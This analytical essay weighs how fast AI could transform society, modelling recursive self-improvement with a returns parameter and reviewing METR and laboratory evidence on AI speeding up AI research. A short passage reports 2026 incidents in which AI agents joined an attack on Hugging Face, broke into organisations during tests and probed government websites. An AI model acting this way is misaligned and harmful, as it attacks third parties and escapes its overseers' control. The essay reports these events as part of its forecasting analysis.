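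One objection is that people have taken up AI much faster than they took up electricity. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, about 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, according to the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Personal computers had reached only half that share after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a chatbot costs nothing and that the same survey put AI use at no more than 3.5 per cent of working hours. Hours of use do matter more than the number of users, but employers have less to arrange when workers already know how to use a tool.

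AI agents are a more serious challenge to the precedent. Factory owners needed new buildings to get the most from electric motors, but an agent can follow plain-English instructions and operate a company's existing software. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent within roughly a year, which is less time than it took to rebuild a factory.

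Evidence from the same company also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Developers took about nine months of using the tools to double their output. In code projects that began before 2022, the gain was 12 per cent and may have been zero, compared with 44 per cent in newer projects. Most large organisations depend on old systems, so their gains may be closer to 12 per cent.

Factories took about forty years to make large gains from electricity. If organisations take as long to adapt to AI, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the large gains will arrive in 2062. If they adapt twice as fast, the gains will arrive by 2042. Slow diffusion is therefore a strong reason to doubt explosive growth by 2030, but a much weaker reason to doubt a great change by 2045.

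### Disruption before productivity

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about organisations that choose to use AI. AI agents can attack an organisation whether or not it has adopted AI, so being slow to adopt it offers no protection against them.

METR investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined it. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

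Governments reacted within weeks. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. Later that month the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the United Nations Security Council, and the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits.

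Figures for national output would not show any of this, and spending on repairs and extra security after a breach can even raise them. Forecasters who wait for growth statistics to change could therefore miss the start of a disruption in security or politics.

The incidents began inside a few companies with the most advanced models, and most people's lives went on as before. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and investigations and summits are ordinary political responses to a new danger. The incidents meet part of the definition of societal disruption, because institutions had to respond quickly, but the change did not spread across a whole society. They also don't support a particular date, because they depended on what a small number of systems could do and how well their owners controlled them, and neither can be inferred from the world's total computing power.

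## Evidence on whether AI can speed up its own development

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from years in which people did the research that improved AI. The best reply to the critics is that this is changing. If AI systems improve AI themselves, progress depends less on the supply of human researchers, and the past relationship between computing power and output may no longer hold.

### Good's argument and the returns it needs

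Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts with a machine defined as better than people at every intellectual task, including designing machines. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

The definition implies that the machine can design a better one, but not that an intelligence explosion will follow. Suppose each new machine does research 10 per cent faster than the last, but each improvement takes 20 per cent more work than the one before. Each improvement then takes about 9 per cent longer, even though every machine is better than its designer. An explosion requires each improvement to speed up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next one.

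A growth equation makes the condition exact. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, starting at 1, and keep the numbers of researchers and chips constant. Suppose each doubling of A makes the next doubling twice as hard, but also multiplies the research done in a year by 2ʳ, because better AI does more of the work. Then

dA/dt = gAʳ

where g is the growth rate at the start and r measures the returns. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that the first takes a year.

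| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (fading) | 41 per cent longer | 75 | 2,500 |
| 0.9 (fading) | 7 per cent longer | 14 | 42 |
| 1 (steady) | the same | 10 | 20 |
| 1.1 (explosive) | 7 per cent shorter | 7.5 | 11 |
| 1.5 (explosive) | 29 per cent shorter | 3.3 | 3.4 |

When r is above one, A reaches infinity at a finite date, after 3.4 years in the last row. Nothing physical can grow to infinity, so r would have to fall at some point. Values of r just above and just below one are hard to tell apart early on. The second doubling takes 12.9 months if r is 0.9 and 11.2 months if r is 1.1, a difference that noisy data would easily hide.

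In practice, companies also add staff and chips every year. Suppose those additions alone would produce progress at a pace P. Each gain lets AI contribute a further gain r times as large, which leads to another r² times as large, and so on. If r is below one, the total pace settles at

P/(1 − r)

With an r of 0.5, AI's help doubles the pace of progress and then stops adding to it, so acceleration does not prove that an explosion is under way. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for outbreaks. Gains compound when the number exceeds one, but progress can be rapid even when it does not, and compounding can begin before anyone notices an acceleration.

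### Walsh's objections

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected machines to surpass people within thirty or forty years but doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. Walsh (2016) argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that AI systems usually improve quickly at first and then meet diminishing returns. For example, if each generation gains only half as much as the one before, a system can improve forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence.

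That example is more pessimistic than the fading cases in the table, where progress slows but has no ceiling. Walsh gave no measurements to support it, and benchmark results since 2023 don't look like a series of halving gains. His general point still stands, because diminishing returns lower r.

Another objection, which he considered one of the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being able to improve at it. Getting better at recognizing speech does not make a network better at designing networks. This was true of the systems of 2016, which only human researchers improved. It is much less true of models that write software, because writing and testing software is a large part of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic showing that Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than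 human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons of research decisions, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

Walsh also borrowed Vernor Vinge's remark that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This is a good objection to the idea that speed alone creates intelligence, but Good's machine can already do AI research, so speed would clearly help it. Walsh was also right that human intelligence needn't be a special tipping point. The argument only requires some level at which a machine can do AI research, though Walsh fairly objected that people may not be clever enough to build one.

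Walsh also argued that some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that faster computers barely help. If solving a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle problems only about ten units larger in the same time. But as he acknowledged, AI researchers mostly use approximate methods that work on typical cases. He added that intelligence may have a ceiling, and that nobody knows whether it is far above the human level. A ceiling would eventually end an intelligence explosion, but it would prevent one only if it were close to the human level.

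### Thorstad, Chalmers and Hutter

An intelligence explosion requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad thought supporters had offered far too little evidence for such an unusual claim. He argued that good ideas become harder to find, that a process speeds up only as much as its slowest essential part, and that decades of exponentially better hardware had produced much less than exponential gains in what computers can do.

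The last point depends on how one measures ability, as with chess ratings. The first two are stronger because they identify measurable reasons for r to be low. Thorstad was also right to stress duration, since one year of acceleration, roughly what the 2026 data show, is little evidence about the next ten doublings.

David Chalmers defended the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2010 paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He assumed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He replied to the worry about diminishing returns by arguing that small differences in ability can have large effects. Alan Turing's brain was not very different from an average one, yet he helped to invent the computer. The example shows that one step in ability can have a large effect, but an explosion needs a long series of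 such steps, and Turing did not design a mind more capable than his own.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter agreed with most of Chalmers's analysis. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) repeated an argument about speed, which he attributed to Ray Solomonoff and quoted in Eliezer Yudkowsky's wording. If computers double in speed after every two years of research, and computers then take over the research, the first doubling takes two years. The computers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings completed after four years.

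This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but research effort rose about eighteenfold over some twenty doublings of chip density, or about 15 per cent per doubling. With that correction, the series ends after 4.7 years instead of four, so difficulty rising at the chip industry's rate would hardly delay a speed explosion. A more serious problem is that faster thinking does not make factories or physical tests run faster.

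Hutter also distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If a whole simulated society runs a thousand times faster, its members notice no change, while people outside see a thousand years of its history in one year. Such a society could disrupt the outside world without any member being more intelligent than a human.

Chalmers and Hutter both thought the most likely obstacle was people choosing not to continue, though neither considered it very likely. This became less hypothetical in 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace and OpenAI paused some of its training.

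### Do experiments need more chips or more researchers?

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which takes computation. If a laboratory gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait to run experiments. The speedup would depend on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which is another elasticity of substitution.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether a shortage of computing power would stop AI from speeding up its own development. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they examined how the companies divided their spending between staff and computation as relative prices changed. In their basic model the two inputs are substitutes, so AI systems doing research could keep making progress with few extra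 chips. In their other model the inputs are complements, and progress would soon stall without more chips.

The two models give different results because the second assumes that useful experiments must be close to the size of the largest current AI models. Under that assumption, a company with ten times as much computing power can't run a larger number of useful experiments if the largest models have also grown tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

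Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computation in 2024 on final training runs, leaving 90 per cent for experiments and other work. They also cite research suggesting that many algorithmic improvements save more computation at large scale than at small scale. In the extreme case, capability would depend on whichever was smaller, the quality of the algorithms or the computation available to use them. If computation were the smaller, better algorithms would not improve capability until the company bought more chips.

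More efficient algorithms make each experiment cheaper, and better researchers may need fewer experiments. To get better data inexpensively, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computation, or both.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly but gave no other help, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The speedup could be larger because people and AI also collaborated on much of the remaining work. However, Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that Anthropic reported no research tasks that Claude completed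 autonomously. In September the company also reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

That month OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements. It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. More than half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that the company's models succeeded without help on only 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than fifteen minutes. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

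OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing power used by internal AI coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is good evidence that its researchers find the agents useful, since they could have used that computing power for experiments instead. But it does not measure how much research the agents helped produce.

An outside test produced less favorable results. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol led to a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and authors may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the results fit the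 other evidence that agents are better at carrying out research than at deciding what a convincing result would be.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most important newer evidence is METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, in which METR found that the company's benchmark scores have recently risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimates that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

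METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, although *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. People still ran the research, mostly with AI as an assistant. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

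The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. The benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check.

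Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions because publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought it hard to say by how much. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models. METR's findings therefore deserve more trust than the companies' own indexes, but they still depend on data that Anthropic supplied.

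In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, it had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, judging that an earlier company report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). A twelvefold gain for individuals is consistent with a doubling for the company. If AI makes half the work twelve times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast.

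In the formula P/(1 − r), a pace 1.9 times as fast gives an r of 0.47, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives 0.23 to 0.67. These values are too high if something other than AI caused part of the acceleration, and too low if AI's help has not yet had its full effect. Only yearly gains that kept growing without a matching rise in spending or staff would show that r had passed one.

### How strong the loop is

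Cunningham, of METR, and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop more directly in September. Data from Epoch AI suggest that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which implies that each doubling of efficiency makes the next one twice as hard. Progress can therefore sustain itself only if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles research effort, which works out at about 15 per cent more effort for each point.

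Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point actually raises engineers' productivity by 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff later reported working four times as fast with AI, which is a gain of about 9 per cent a point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also expect the gain from each point to rise, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

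Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies that less than a doubling would be enough. The choice of productivity figure can explain much of this gap. The table shows r recalculated from three speed-ups and three estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The lower two speed-ups are the ends of the range in METR's survey of technical workers.

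| AI's speed-up of research over 16 points | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.18 |

The top left value would have to rise about sevenfold to reach one, which is in Naam's range, while the bottom right value is already above one. All three rates of algorithmic progress come from published estimates, so the available data don't yet rule out either a weak loop or an explosive one. If research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's hundredfold rise in AI coding might suggest, the values in the table are too high.

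The newest staff polls are also inconclusive. Employees reported twice as much benefit from Anthropic's best internal model as they had from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If individual productivity measured research effort, this doubling would put the loop above the threshold, as long as the two models were less than 4.5 points apart. But the employees were guessing, and much of the research also depends on experiments.

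Naam's main theoretical point is that the difficulty of AI research rises faster than intelligence, so each improvement produces a smaller speed-up than the last. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from a model of research spending, according to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. Smith also describes a reply by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years. Patel is right that abilities can arrive suddenly, but a proof can be checked as soon as it is finished, whereas checking a new training method may mean waiting for an expensive experiment.

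Even a self-sustaining loop might not spread to the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output. Algorithmic progress could accelerate through feedback from the narrow capabilities alone. The researchers think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid advances in programming and mathematics and slow ones in messier work. The acceleration could also be short-lived. If two processes each use half of a model's computation and AI makes one of them infinitely efficient, the model still needs half as much computation as before.

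*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a forum essay, argues that a system can become good at solving problems only by encountering them, and that most problems are found in the real world, where gaining experience takes time. The claim seems too strong, because language models learned much from written records of other people's experience. It is more convincing for skills that people rarely write down.

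### Warnings and shorter forecasts

In September 2026 more than twenty researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found modern AI, as well as Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to the Israeli news site Srugim, they warned that one organisation could end up with a digital workforce equivalent to millions of top researchers, and that governments might have little time to act once an explosion began. By mid-2028, according to some tentative extrapolations in the paper, AI will be automating research projects that take people months.

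The signatories asked governments to require regular reports on AI research, place independent auditors inside companies, prepare emergency plans and limit how much advanced systems may improve in a given period. Their warning deserves attention because some of them can see unpublished results, though companies also benefit when people believe their products are powerful. A workforce of millions of AI systems would still need enough chips to run its experiments. But preparing for an intelligence explosion makes sense even if the chance of one is modest, because waiting for proof could leave no time to respond.

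METR's report led several forecasters to expect faster progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that estimates of Anthropic's speed-up had risen from at least 1.5 to 1.9 in about six weeks. He wrote that naively extrapolating this trend would put full self-improvement less than a year away. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he put the chance that an AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and warned that some people were overreacting to the report.

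The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 mostly reflects better information, because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. It does not measure how much faster research became in those six weeks. METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

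### What the loop does to forecasts from spending

The value of r determines how much the end of the spending boom would matter. Suppose budgets stop growing while chips keep getting 1.5 times better value each year. Training computation then grows 1.5-fold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the other two-thirds goes on computation and the number of researchers stays constant, research effort grows by a factor of 1.5^(2/3), or 1.31. Algorithms improve at the same rate, so without help from AI, effective computation grows 1.97-fold a year. With the loop, it grows by a factor of

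1.97^(1/(1 − r))

| r | Yearly growth in effective computation with flat budgets |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 times |
| 0.25 | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 3.9 times |
| 0.73 | 12 times |
| 0.9 | about 860 times |

Effective computation has recently grown about twelvefold a year, assuming only a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. An r of 0.73 would be enough to maintain that pace without any growth in spending. If r is higher, forecasts based on spending would underestimate progress, and limits on what companies can afford would delay it much less than critics expect. Forecasts that extend the recent trend would overestimate progress if r is lower, because better algorithms have also depended on growing budgets. At an r of 0.28, the value in the earlier table for a twofold speed-up and threefold algorithmic progress, flat budgets would cut growth from twelvefold to about 2.6-fold a year.
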